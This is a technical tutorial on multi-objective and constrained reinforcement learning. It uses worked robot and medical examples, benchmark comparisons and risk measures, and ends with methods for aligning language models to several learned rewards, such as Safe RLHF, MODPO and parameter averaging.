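For the delivery robot, p(c) = 8 − c/2 for limits between 2 and 6, and 17 − 2c for limits between 6 and 8. The multiplier λ is the size of the slope, which is the performance lost for each extra point of safety required. It is 0.5 near a limit of 3 and 2 near a limit of 7.

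The result depends on being able to randomise. If the robot had to use one of its six deterministic policies, the best performance would be 6, from E, but the lowest bound would still be 6.5, leaving a gap of 0.5. A gap can also reappear when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap that disappears when the transition probabilities are known exactly. Neural networks cause less difficulty in theory. Paternain and colleagues showed that if a network can imitate every policy to within ε in each state, its visit frequencies differ from those of the policy it imitates by at most ε/(1 − γ).

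#### Why this doesn't produce the policy

Because the gap is zero, the operators know that 6.5 is achievable and that the right multiplier is 0.5. They still don't know which policy to use, because B, C and the mixture they want are all optimal at λ = 0.5.

The patrol robot is an even clearer case. It has one multiplier for each site, and the right value for both is 1. At these values the robot earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal, including one that never visits the second site. If both multipliers are slightly lower, the best policy spends half its time at the base. If the multiplier for one site is slightly higher, the best policy stays at that site forever. None of these policies meets both limits.

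The 2019 paper stated that algorithms with an adjustable multiplier converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. In 2021, the same four researchers used the patrol example to show that the policy generally does not converge to an optimal one.

### Updating the multiplier while the robot works

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by treating the multiplier as part of the state. They train one policy that takes λ as an additional input, using many different values of λ. This is much the same as training a network that takes the weights as an input. During use, λ continues to change according to

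λ ← max(0, λ − η × (measured safety − 3))

where η is a step size. Suppose the delivery robot starts at λ = 0 with η = 0.1 and updates λ after every run. It begins with C, whose safety is 1 below the limit, so λ rises by 0.1 per run. Once λ passes 0.5, the robot switches to B. B's safety is 3 above the limit, so a single run lowers λ by 0.3. From then on, the robot follows C three times for every run with B, and its average is exactly (6.5, 3).

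The multiplier keeps a running record of how far the robot has fallen behind its safety target. Unlike a mixture policy, this method doesn't require calculating the shares in advance.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average on each constrained objective meets its limit with probability one. The average main reward is within ηb²/2 of the best possible value, where b bounds the difference between a step's reward and its limit. A smaller step size η therefore tightens this bound but makes λ slower to react. Like the theorem on the duality gap, the proof assumes that some policy meets every limit by some margin.

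In a simulated test of the method, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

An ordinary algorithm that adjusts λ during training would also meet the limits on average if training never stopped. But it has to relearn its policy each time the multiplier crosses a threshold. In the patrol example, a multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 training runs, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

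*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates a multiplier during deployment, in tasks with a range of cost limits. In four of its five tasks, the average multiplier peaked within the first three episodes and then slowly declined.

### Strict rankings and thresholds

A strict ranking of objectives, or lexicographic order, needs neither a weight nor a limit. In 1998, Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári published an early algorithm for learning with such a ranking. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks and proved that their algorithms converge under suitable conditions. They recommend a strict ranking when people want a policy that is as safe as possible but don't know how safe the environment allows it to be. For example, a limit of 9 would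 rule out every policy for the delivery robot, but a strict ranking always selects one.

The disadvantage is that even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any loss of performance. Suppose an upgrade raised B's safety from 6 to 7.99. A strict ranking would still choose A, giving up 4 points of performance for 0.01 points of safety. Few operators would want this, especially since they could hardly measure a safety difference that small.

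Skalse and colleagues allow a small tolerance τ. In each state, the agent keeps every action whose safety value is within τ of the best, then picks the one among them with the highest performance. The safety losses can add up over a run, to at most τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 could therefore reduce safety by one point.

#### When a large weight has the same effect

For a finite set of policies, a large enough weight on safety selects the same policy as a strict ranking. The weight λ has to exceed the performance that any other policy gains over A, divided by the safety it loses. Among the six policies, B has the largest ratio, 4/2 = 2, so any λ above 2 selects A. After the upgrade, the ratio would be 4/0.01 = 400. To know how large the weight must be, the operators need to know how small the differences in safety are.

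Even then, the weighted sum and the strict ranking agree only on the top choice. At λ = 3, the weighted sum ranks B above D, although D is safer, so training that falls short of the optimum could return the wrong policy. If the robot can choose from a continuous range, there may be no weight large enough to match the strict ranking. Suppose the robot's performance is its speed v and its safety is −v². A strict ranking makes it stand still, but with a multiplier of λ its best speed is 1/(2λ), which is never zero.

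Large weights can also be harmful. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. In one small task, a multiplier of 3 reduced agents' return by more than a quarter, while in two others agents kept over three quarters of their return at a multiplier of 30.

#### Capping safety at a threshold

Thresholded lexicographic ordering is a compromise between a limit and a strict ranking. It compares policies on min(safety, threshold) and breaks ties by performance, so safety above the threshold doesn't count. With a threshold of 3, every policy except C has a capped safety of 3, and the ordering selects E because it has the highest performance of these, 6. The limit gives the same answer for a single deterministic policy. If no policy reaches the threshold, the ordering still selects the safest one. As with other utilities that are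 not additive over time, the agent has to keep track of the rewards it has collected so far.

#### Results with strict rankings

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with methods for constrained problems. In *GridNav*, an agent crosses a large grid with unsafe squares, and at each step it has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. Their value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. Two policy-based versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the competing methods. These two versions also use Lagrange multipliers, because they solve a sequence of constrained problems with the limit set just below the best safety found.

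In a driving task with dense traffic, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random. The agents could not improve on safety, so they pursued their second priority and learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues regard this as graceful failure, but it would be the wrong outcome for a real car.

### Violations after training and during it

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive recent comparison in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots. They trained each method for 500 million steps on eight tasks with three levels of difficulty, usually ten times per setting. The average cost of an episode had to stay below 25.

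The table gives final results for two tasks at the easiest level. In *Point Push*, an agent pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. In *Humanoid Velocity*, a simulated human runs without exceeding a speed limit. The last column covers all 24 settings.

| Method | How it treats cost | *Point Push*: reward, cost | *Humanoid Velocity*: reward, cost | Settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
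| PPO | ignores it | 64.5, 227.7 | 5,376, 1,153 | 12% |
| PPOCost | fixed weight of 1 | 26.9, 150.8 | 2,221, 1.0 | 50% |
| PPOLag | adjusts a multiplier | 26.6, 17.6 | 2,443, 12.0 | 96% |
| PPOPID | adjusts a multiplier, with damping | 17.2, 19.9 | 2,416, 14.3 | 79% |
| P3O | raises a penalty after violations | 47.7, 26.7 | 1,626, 19.3 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | restricts each policy update | 64.3, 24.4 | 228, 3.1 | 83% |
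| CRPO | alternates between reward and cost | 17.3, 25.0 | 2,824, 29.0 | 58% |
| PPOSauté | adds the remaining cost budget to the state | 41.7, 244.3 | 2,867, 480.5 | 25% |

The practical problem with weights is that the same weight can lead to very different costs on different tasks. The fixed weight of 1 led to six times the permitted cost on *Point Push*, but only 4% of the permitted cost on *Humanoid Velocity*.

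PPOLag was the most reliable method, missing the limit in only one of the 24 settings, with a cost of 25.3. Several other failures were about as narrow, so the percentages make some methods look worse than they were. But PPOLag was often overcautious. On the hardest version of *Point Push*, it earned a reward of 5.8, compared with 40.8 for FOCOPS, which was also within the limit. FOCOPS, however, barely learned to run on *Humanoid Velocity*. Some of these differences come from the hyperparameters, not the methods. With a tighter cap on the size of policy updates, PPOLag's reward on the easiest version of *Point Push* rose from 25 to 81 in shorter runs.

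PPOSauté's poor results show that adding information about the limit to the state is not enough. The original Sauté method gives an infinite penalty once the budget is gone, but the benchmark used a penalty of −1. Raising the penalty to −20 reduced the cost on a navigation task from 93.6 to 12.2, but also reduced the reward from 34.6 to −11.2. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which allows proofs of bounds on both lost reward and total violation.

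#### Costs while the agent is learning

A policy that ends training within the limit may have exceeded it many times during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured this for PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS at the easiest level. On *Humanoid Velocity*, all four ended within the limit, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout training. P3O exceeded it by an average of more than 25 over the whole of training, so its episodes averaged more than twice the limit. On *Point Push* and another navigation task, all four methods noticeably violated the limit, because the agent first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe.

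PPOPID had smaller violations than PPOLag on every task where either method exceeded the limit. It adjusts the multiplier based on past violations, the current violation and how fast the cost is changing, which reduces the multiplier's swings. It is harder to tune when there are several limits. *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of settings kept costs relatively stable near their limits in its task. In *CRAX*, which had one limit, most settings made little difference to the final cost.

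If an agent trains in simulation, its violations do real harm only after training. A delivery robot that learned on real streets could also do harm during training, so it would need another safeguard, such as a safety filter that replaces dangerous actions before the robot carries them out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training while performing at least as well as standard constrained methods. However, the filter must leave the agent enough freedom, and someone has to know before training starts which actions are dangerous.

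### One constrained policy or the whole set

If the limit is fixed, the operators don't need the whole CCS. Once linear support has found A, C and B, they only have to test the corner between B and C, because the limit of 3 lies between the safety values of those two. This takes four solver calls instead of five. The saving is usually greater with a large CCS, because most corners are far from the limit.

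If the limit may change, the complete set soon becomes the better choice. For a new limit c, the operators find the two neighbouring policies with safety just above and just below it, S₊ and S₋, and follow the safer one with probability

q = (c − S₋) / (S₊ − S₋)

For a limit of 3 this gives (3 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1/4, and for a limit of 5 it gives 3/4. Neither limit needs new training, whereas a method that learns a single constrained policy would have to train again for each one, as Tomilin and colleagues did with PPOLag for limits of 15, 25 and 35. They found that tightening the limit by 10 lowered the reward by much more than loosening it by 10 raised it, as one would expect if p(c) is concave. With the whole set, the operators could see this curve before choosing a limit.

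Learned values make the calculation less reliable. If C's true safety were 1.8 instead of 2, the mixture with q = 1/4 would have a safety of 2.85, below the limit of 3. The operators could leave a margin, or they could choose between B and C during use with a multiplier that is adjusted according to the measured safety. The robot would then follow B in two runs out of seven instead of one in four, which would bring the average safety back to 3.

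The constrained approach is better suited to problems with many limits, because each limit adds only one multiplier, while the CCS can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. If the robot must use a single deterministic policy, the operators need a method that can find policies outside the CCS, such as IPRO.

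## Average results and single runs

The mixture that follows B in a quarter of runs and C in the rest has an average safety of 3, exactly at the operators' limit. But each run follows either B, with an expected safety of 6, or C, with an expected safety of 2. Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on whether the operators care about the average over many runs or about each run.

### Two ways to apply a utility function

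Let G be the return of one run, written as a list with a total for each objective, and let u be a utility function. There are two ways to score a policy:

utility of the average: u(E[G])
average utility: E[u(G)]

The utility of the average return is called scalarised expected returns (SER), and the average utility of single runs is called expected scalarised returns (ESR). The earlier sections used SER, since they scored policies by their value vectors. Roijers and colleagues consider SER appropriate when the same user runs a policy many times and the returns accumulate. ESR fits better when the policy runs only a few times, or when each run affects a different person. In 2013 they knew of no work on MOMDPs that used ESR.

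*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a power plant with limited emissions. If the regulator limits the total for the year, a clean day can make up for a dirty one, so the operator should average the daily results and then calculate the utility of that average. If the regulator fines the plant for every day above a limit, the operator should calculate the utility of each day's result first and then average those utilities.

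For weighted sums, the two scores are equal because w·E[G] = E[w·G], so a CCS serves users with linear utility in both cases. With nonlinear utilities, they can rank policies in opposite order. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who wants a balance between efficacy and comfort, so the utility is the product of the two. A risky treatment gives either (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and a steady one always gives (0.45, 0.45).

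| Treatment | Average result | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Steady | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |

The risky treatment Pareto-dominates the steady one on average, although everyone who takes it gets either no efficacy or no comfort. A method that keeps only the Pareto front of average results would discard the steady treatment before the patient could consider it.

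Ranking options by average utility sometimes selects a riskier one than ranking them by the utility of the average. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues also compare two lotteries using the utility x² + y². One pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and the other pays (1, 3) nine times out of ten and (10, 2) otherwise. The first lottery has the higher utility of the average, 18 against 12.02, but the second has the higher average utility, 19.4 against 19, because squaring magnifies the rare payment of 10.

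### What a mixture does after deployment

Suppose the robot's operators count performance only if safety is at least 3, and that every policy earns exactly its value vector on every run. The utility of the average result is then 6.5 for the mixture of B and C, 6 for E and 5 for B. If we instead compute the utility of each run and then average, E and B still score 6 and 5, but the mixture scores only ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 0 = 1.25, because C's safety is below 3.

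This is an extreme case of a general rule. If u applies to each run, the average utility of a mixture is the average of its members' scores, so it can't exceed the best member's score. Operators who care about single runs therefore never gain by drawing a policy at random. The advantages of mixtures described in the earlier sections exist only when u applies to the average result.

The timing of the draw also matters. If 100 robots each draw a policy once, when they are installed, about 75 of them will follow C for as long as they operate. The fleet has an average safety of about 3, but people who live on the route of one of those 75 robots get an expected safety of 2 every day.

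If each robot draws again before every run, the average safety value of the policies it has drawn approaches 3. After 100 runs, this average has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so it will usually be between 2.65 and 3.35. Three quarters of the runs still follow C. A fixed rotation of three runs with C and one with B would remove the variation in the average, but the runs with C would be no safer.

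Roijers and colleagues object to mixtures in medicine for this reason. A policy could give one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next little relief with few side effects. The averages might look excellent, but each patient would probably be unhappy. In their practical guide, Hayes and colleagues reject any random dam-control policy that might open the gates and drain the reservoir, even if its other outcomes are optimal.

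For the delivery robot, E is a good alternative to the mixture, although it is outside the CCS. Its performance is half a point lower, but its expected safety is above the limit in every run.

### Rare, large losses

Even a single deterministic policy can have very different results from run to run. Suppose two policies have the same performance, but one loses 1 point of safety in every run, while the other loses 1,000 points in one run out of 1,000 and nothing in the rest. Both have an expected loss of 1 and therefore the same value vector, so they score equally under any weights, and any limit on expected safety either allows both or rules out both.

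Average utility can distinguish the two policies if the utility is nonlinear. If the harm grows with the square of the loss, the average harm is 1 for the steady policy and 1,000 for the other. But if the company is liable for at most 100 points per run and counts only what it has to pay, the average cost is 1 for the steady policy and 0.1 for the other, so it would choose the rare disaster. Maximizing average utility protects the people on the street only if the utility function includes the harm to them.

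A common measure of tail risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share α of runs. With α = 5%, the steady policy has a CVaR of 1. For the other policy, the worst 50 runs in 1,000 include one loss of 1,000 and 49 losses of zero, so its CVaR is 20. With α = 0.1% it is 1,000. CVaR can also be written as

CVaR = the minimum over c of [c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/α]

where L is the loss in one run. For any fixed c, the expression in brackets is the average of a function of the run's loss. An agent could therefore solve the problem for several values of c, as it would for average utility, and keep the best result.

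Like the rare collisions mentioned earlier, these disasters are easy to miss in testing. The operators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, and until they saw one, the dangerous policy would look better than the steady policy.

Many risk measures are also hard to optimise step by step. Roijers and colleagues cite a review by Boris Defourny, Damien Ernst and Louis Wehenkel, which found that many are nonlinear and don't add up over time. An easier option is to add another reward that signals when the agent enters an error state, as Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki did in 2005. If the robot gets −1 on this objective when a disaster ends the run, its expected undiscounted total is minus the probability of a disaster. The two policies then score 0 and −0.001, and linear support can treat this probability like any other objective. But the designers have to decide in advance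 what counts as a disaster, and some measures, such as the variance of the return, can't be expressed as a sum of rewards.

### Why the agent may need a memory

When average utility matters, the best action can depend on the rewards the agent has already received. Roijers and colleagues give an example where utility is min(first objective, second objective). An agent reaches the same state having earned either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and can then earn either (4, 4) or (0, 5). The table gives the final totals and their utilities, ignoring discounting.

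| Total so far | After earning (4, 4) | After earning (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (9, 4), utility 4 | (5, 5), utility 5 |
| (3, 3) | (7, 7), utility 7 | (3, 8), utility 3 |

The agent should take (0, 5) in the first case and (4, 4) in the second. If both cases are equally likely, this gives an average utility of 6. Without memory, the agent gets 5.5 if it always takes (4, 4), 4 if it always takes (0, 5) and 4.75 if it tosses a coin.

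Roijers and colleagues apply the minimum to expected values. By that score, the coin toss does as well as a memory, because its average total is (6, 6), whose minimum is 6. In this example, an agent that may randomise therefore needs the memory only if it is judged by average utility.

The standard Bellman update ignores past rewards, because a weighted sum adds the same past amount to every option. The minimum of past plus future rewards can't be split up like this. Taken alone, (4, 4) has a utility of 4 and (0, 5) has a utility of 0, so an algorithm that looked only at future rewards would take (4, 4) even when the total so far is (5, 0). In the notation of Hayes and colleagues' guide, with R⁻ for the rewards already received and R⁺ for those to come:

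max E[u(R⁻ + R⁺)] ≠ u(R⁻) + max E[u(R⁺)]

Including the running totals in the state solves this problem but makes the state space much larger, as with the Tchebycheff function. A tree search can instead evaluate complete runs and apply the utility function to their totals. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues describe such a method, but it works only if the utility function is known in advance.

### Sets of policies for single runs

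If the utility function is unknown, an algorithm has to keep the whole distribution of returns for each policy, not just its value vector. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues define dominance between such distributions. For any vector v with one level per objective, let F(v) be the probability that a run's return is at or below v on every objective. One policy dominates another if its F is never higher and is lower for at least one v. The ESR set consists of the policies that no other policy dominates.

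They tested an algorithm for finding this set on two problems in which the agent makes a single choice among five options. In one of them, the options are vaccines with uncertain safety and effectiveness, each rated from 0 to 5. The ESR set contains two vaccines:

| Vaccine | Average safety | Average effectiveness | Chance of a safety rating below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.85 | 0% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 20% |

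Vaccine 3 is better than vaccine 1 on both averages, so the Pareto front excludes vaccine 1. A patient who wants to avoid severe side effects could still reasonably choose vaccine 1. The algorithm took about 120,000 trials to find this set and about 100,000 in the other problem. These numbers are high for five options, partly because the test required the learned probabilities F(v) to be within 0.01 of the true ones.

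#### The cost of keeping distributions

Röpke and colleagues use a stricter definition of dominance, which also requires a clear advantage in the distribution of at least one objective. They call the set of policies that remain undominated the distributional undominated set, and prove that it always includes the Pareto front. A smaller version, the convex distributional undominated set, also excludes policies dominated by a mixture of other policies.

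Their algorithm extends Pareto Q-learning from sets of value vectors to sets of distributions. They tested it on five random two-objective problems of each size. The percentages in the table are shares of the distributional undominated set.

| States, actions, steps | Policies in the set | In the convex version | On the Pareto front | In the convex hull | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
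| 5, 2, 3 | 13 | 96% | 40% | 36% | 1 minute |
| 10, 3, 5 | 372 | 61% | 6% | 3% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 15, 4, 7 | 639 | 53% | 3% | 1% | 17 hours |

A problem with 15 states is tiny, and people could hardly compare several hundred policies by hand. The sets may also be incomplete, because the algorithm merged similar distributions whenever a set grew beyond 10, 15 or 20 members, depending on the problem's size. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) applies the distributional approach to coordination graphs.

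#### Utilities the proofs leave out

Both papers prove that a dominated policy is never the best choice, but only for utilities under which more of one objective never makes the other more valuable. The patient's product utility doesn't meet this condition, because comfort is worth more when the treatment works. The minimum doesn't meet it either.

Suppose the patient has a third treatment, which is equally likely to give (0, 0) or (0.9, 1). Its average utility is 0.45, the highest of the three. The risky treatment has an average utility of 0, but it dominates the third treatment under both definitions, largely because it is never bad on both objectives at once. Both sets would therefore leave out the third treatment. The steady treatment stays in both, although the proofs don't guarantee this for a product utility.

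### How random transitions mislead value-based methods

Chance can also cause problems for users who care only about the utility of the average result. Peter Vamplew and co-authors reported in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that when transitions are random, methods such as Q-learning may miss the best policy and even settle on a Pareto-dominated one.

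For example, suppose the delivery robot has to cross two streets and can cross each one carefully or fast. Crossing carefully always works and takes 12 minutes on the first street and 10 on the second. Crossing fast takes 6 and 8 minutes, but each fast crossing has a 10% chance of failing, which ends the run. The operators want the fastest policy that succeeds at least 88% of the time.

| First street | Second street | Chance of success | Average time in minutes |
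|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 100% | 22 |
| careful | fast | 90% | 20 |
| fast | careful | 90% | 15 |
| fast | fast | 81% | 13.2 |

The best policy is to cross the first street fast and the second carefully, but an agent that applies the threshold in each state will not find it. At the second street, crossing fast succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the 88% threshold, so the agent chooses it. Given that choice, crossing the first street carefully gives a total success rate of 90% and crossing it fast gives 81%, so the agent has to cross it carefully. It averages 20 minutes, while the best policy has the same success rate and averages 15.

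Remembering past rewards doesn't help, because every run that reaches the second street has succeeded so far. The agent would need to account for the runs that failed on the first street, but its values for the second street contain no information about them.

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*. According to the 2024 preprint, their main test is Space Traders, a small task with nine deterministic policies. The agent uses thresholded lexicographic ordering to look for the fastest policy with a success rate of at least 0.88. They found that methods that solve the original task may fail after small changes to the environment or the rewards, and concluded that these methods are not a general solution.

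Linear support would avoid the mistake in the two-street example, because the rewards are additive once the weights are fixed. If a successful delivery is worth between 20 and 70 minutes, the policy that crosses the first street fast and the second carefully has the highest weighted sum, so it is in the CCS.

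## Language models trained on several rewards

Developers learn scores for how helpful or harmful a chatbot's answer is from people's judgements, because no formula measures these qualities. The framework of the earlier sections still applies, with the language model as a stochastic policy, the prompt as the state and the answer as the action. The main difference is that developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. This penalty makes the best policy change gradually with the reward weights and lets developers combine models they trained separately.

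### Learned scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer y a score r(y), to predict the annotators' choices:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

A lead of 1 point means that annotators prefer the answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95%.

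Asking annotators about each objective separately can produce a separate score for each. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer rates higher on helpfulness, but a refusal rates higher on harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when giving a single overall preference.

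Some scores can be assigned without annotators. For example, to limit computing costs, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave answers to maths problems a reward of 1 if they stayed within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0 otherwise.

Developers usually add the scores, with or without weights, so that they can reuse the standard training pipeline for one reward. But the gap between two answers on a learned score measures how consistently annotators prefer one to the other, not how much the difference matters. Suppose a rude answer scores 3 points lower because nearly all annotators object to it, while an answer with possibly dangerous medical advice scores only 0.5 points lower because annotators disagree about the danger. With equal weights, the rudeness would lower the total six times as much as the medical advice.

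### The best policy for each choice of weights

A model that maximised learned scores alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For one prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y) w·r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Both sums run over all possible answers. The second one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy follows in four steps:

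1. Define π_w(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w·r(y)/β) / Z_w, where Z_w is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives w·r(y) = β log(π_w(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z_w.
3. Substitute this into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving β log Z_w − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_w(y)).
4. The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π_w. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same, so π_w is the one best policy.

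If objective i has all the weight, the best policy πᵢ is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(rᵢ(y)/β). Raising each of these policies to the power of its weight and multiplying them gives π_w again, because the weights sum to 1 and the reference therefore appears exactly once:

π_w(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂ × … × πₘ(y)^wₘ

The best policy for any weights is therefore a weighted product of the single-reward policies, provided they all have the same reference model and β.

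Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.5. At weights of (0.75, 0.25), the weighted scores are 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by β gives 1, so the first answer has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

The product rule gives the same result. The policy for the first reward picks the first answer with probability 0.88, and the policy for the second reward picks it with probability 0.12. The products are 0.88^0.75 × 0.12^0.25 ≈ 0.53 for the first answer and about 0.20 for the second, so the normalized probability of the first answer is 0.53/(0.53 + 0.20), or about 0.73. A mixture policy that drew one of the two models at random with weights 0.75 and 0.25 would pick the first answer with probability 0.69.

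Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the second answer when the first weight is below 0.5 and always the first when it is above. With the penalty, the probability of the first answer is 40% at a weight of 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 60% at 0.6. The penalty has the same effect here as Lu and colleagues' entropy bonus because the reference model gives both answers equal probability. A weaker penalty makes this change more abrupt. With β = 0.05, raising the weight from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the probability from 12% to 88%.

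Therefore, no finite set of models can contain the exact best policy for every choice of weights. The earlier argument for a finite CCS doesn't apply here because it relied on a fixed reward for each action, and the penalty depends on the whole policy. But a finite set can come close. By step 3, a user with weights w who gets the model for weights w′ loses β times the divergence of π_w′ from π_w. In the example, a user with weights (0.75, 0.25) who gets the model for equal weights receives 0.50 instead of 0.56.

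### Training, decoding and averaging

#### One training run per trade-off

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, use the equation in step 2 to train a model for given weights without reinforcement learning. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), learns directly from annotators' comparisons. Nobody can calculate Z_w, which sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for two answers to one prompt and cancels when one subtracts their scores. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, this leaves

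helpfulness lead = (βd − (1 − w)m) / w

Here d is the first answer's lead in log(π/π_ref), and m is its lead in harmlessness according to a separate reward model. Training adjusts the language model until the formula predicts which answer the annotators chose as more helpful. In the two-answer example, if the first reward is helpfulness, d is 1 and m is −1, so the formula gives (0.5 + 0.25)/0.75 = 1, which is the first answer's true lead in helpfulness.

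In theory, MODPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards. In practice, the learned harmlessness score, limited data and network training introduce approximations. On a safety task, training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good overall, though reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily be harmless by refusing to answer. Zhou and colleagues used only automatic evaluators.

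#### Multiplying probabilities

MODPO needs a new model for each choice of weights. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead trains one model per objective and applies the product rule while generating text. At each step, the method raises each model's probability for the next token to the power of that objective's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product.

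The product rule is exact for complete answers but only approximate for single tokens. Suppose two equally weighted models each start with "yes" 60% of the time and otherwise answer "no" and stop. After "yes", one model adds a long explanation with probability 0.99 and a short one otherwise, while the other model does the reverse. The product for "no" is 0.4, while the product for "yes" with either explanation is 0.6 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.06. The best complete answer is "no", but the token-by-token method starts with "yes" because it doesn't account for the models' later disagreement.

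The single-objective models are also imperfect. Shi and colleagues show that sampling complete answers from the product loses at most 2e^C × L when each model's log-probabilities are within L of the optimal ones and the reference model's divergence from both the trained and the optimal models is at most C. For L = 0.1, the limit is about 0.54 with C = 1 and about 4 with C = 3.

#### Averaging parameters

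In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) also train one model per objective, but then average the networks' parameters into a single model. Averaging parameters is generally not the same as multiplying probabilities, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. The two methods agree at each token only in special cases, such as when the models differ only in a final linear layer.

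The method therefore assumes that the averaged model scores at least as well on every objective as the average of the original models' scores. It also assumes that all the possible averages together form a Pareto coverage set. Rame and colleagues prove that both assumptions hold approximately in a simplified case, which is reasonable when the networks' parameters stay close together. Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual penalty, no average of the parameters is optimal for some problems.

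Averaging parameters often works well in practice. Starting from LLaMA-7B, Rame and colleagues compared it with separate training runs that used many different reward weightings. They measured the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176 and separate training scored 1.186. But when Shi and colleagues weighted three objectives equally, multiplying probabilities gave a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging parameters.

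The table gives the costs for two objectives and 11 evenly spaced settings of the weights.

| Method | Models to train | Models to run for each answer | Exact in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 11 | 1 | yes, at the trained weights |
| Multiplying probabilities | 2 | 2 | for complete answers only |
| Averaging parameters | 2 | 1 | no |

### Harmlessness as a limit

Dai and colleagues treat harmlessness as a constraint rather than a weighted objective. They train a cost model on comparisons between answers and on labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, so a cost above zero should indicate an unsafe answer. They then train the language model to maximise helpfulness, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost, plus a chosen margin, at or below zero.

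Safe RLHF applied its method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and collected new comparisons in each round. From the second round on, it also searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and added them to the training data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. They also rated the final model as more helpful.

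The comparison with fixed weights is less conclusive. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Training with the extreme weights sacrificed one objective for the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier. But in theory, training with a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier has the same optimum, because the penalty for leaving the reference model removes the ties that made fixed weights unreliable for the delivery robot. Perhaps none of the seven weights was close enough to that multiplier, since they tried none between 2 and 5. Adjusting the multiplier at least means that developers don't have to search for the right weight.

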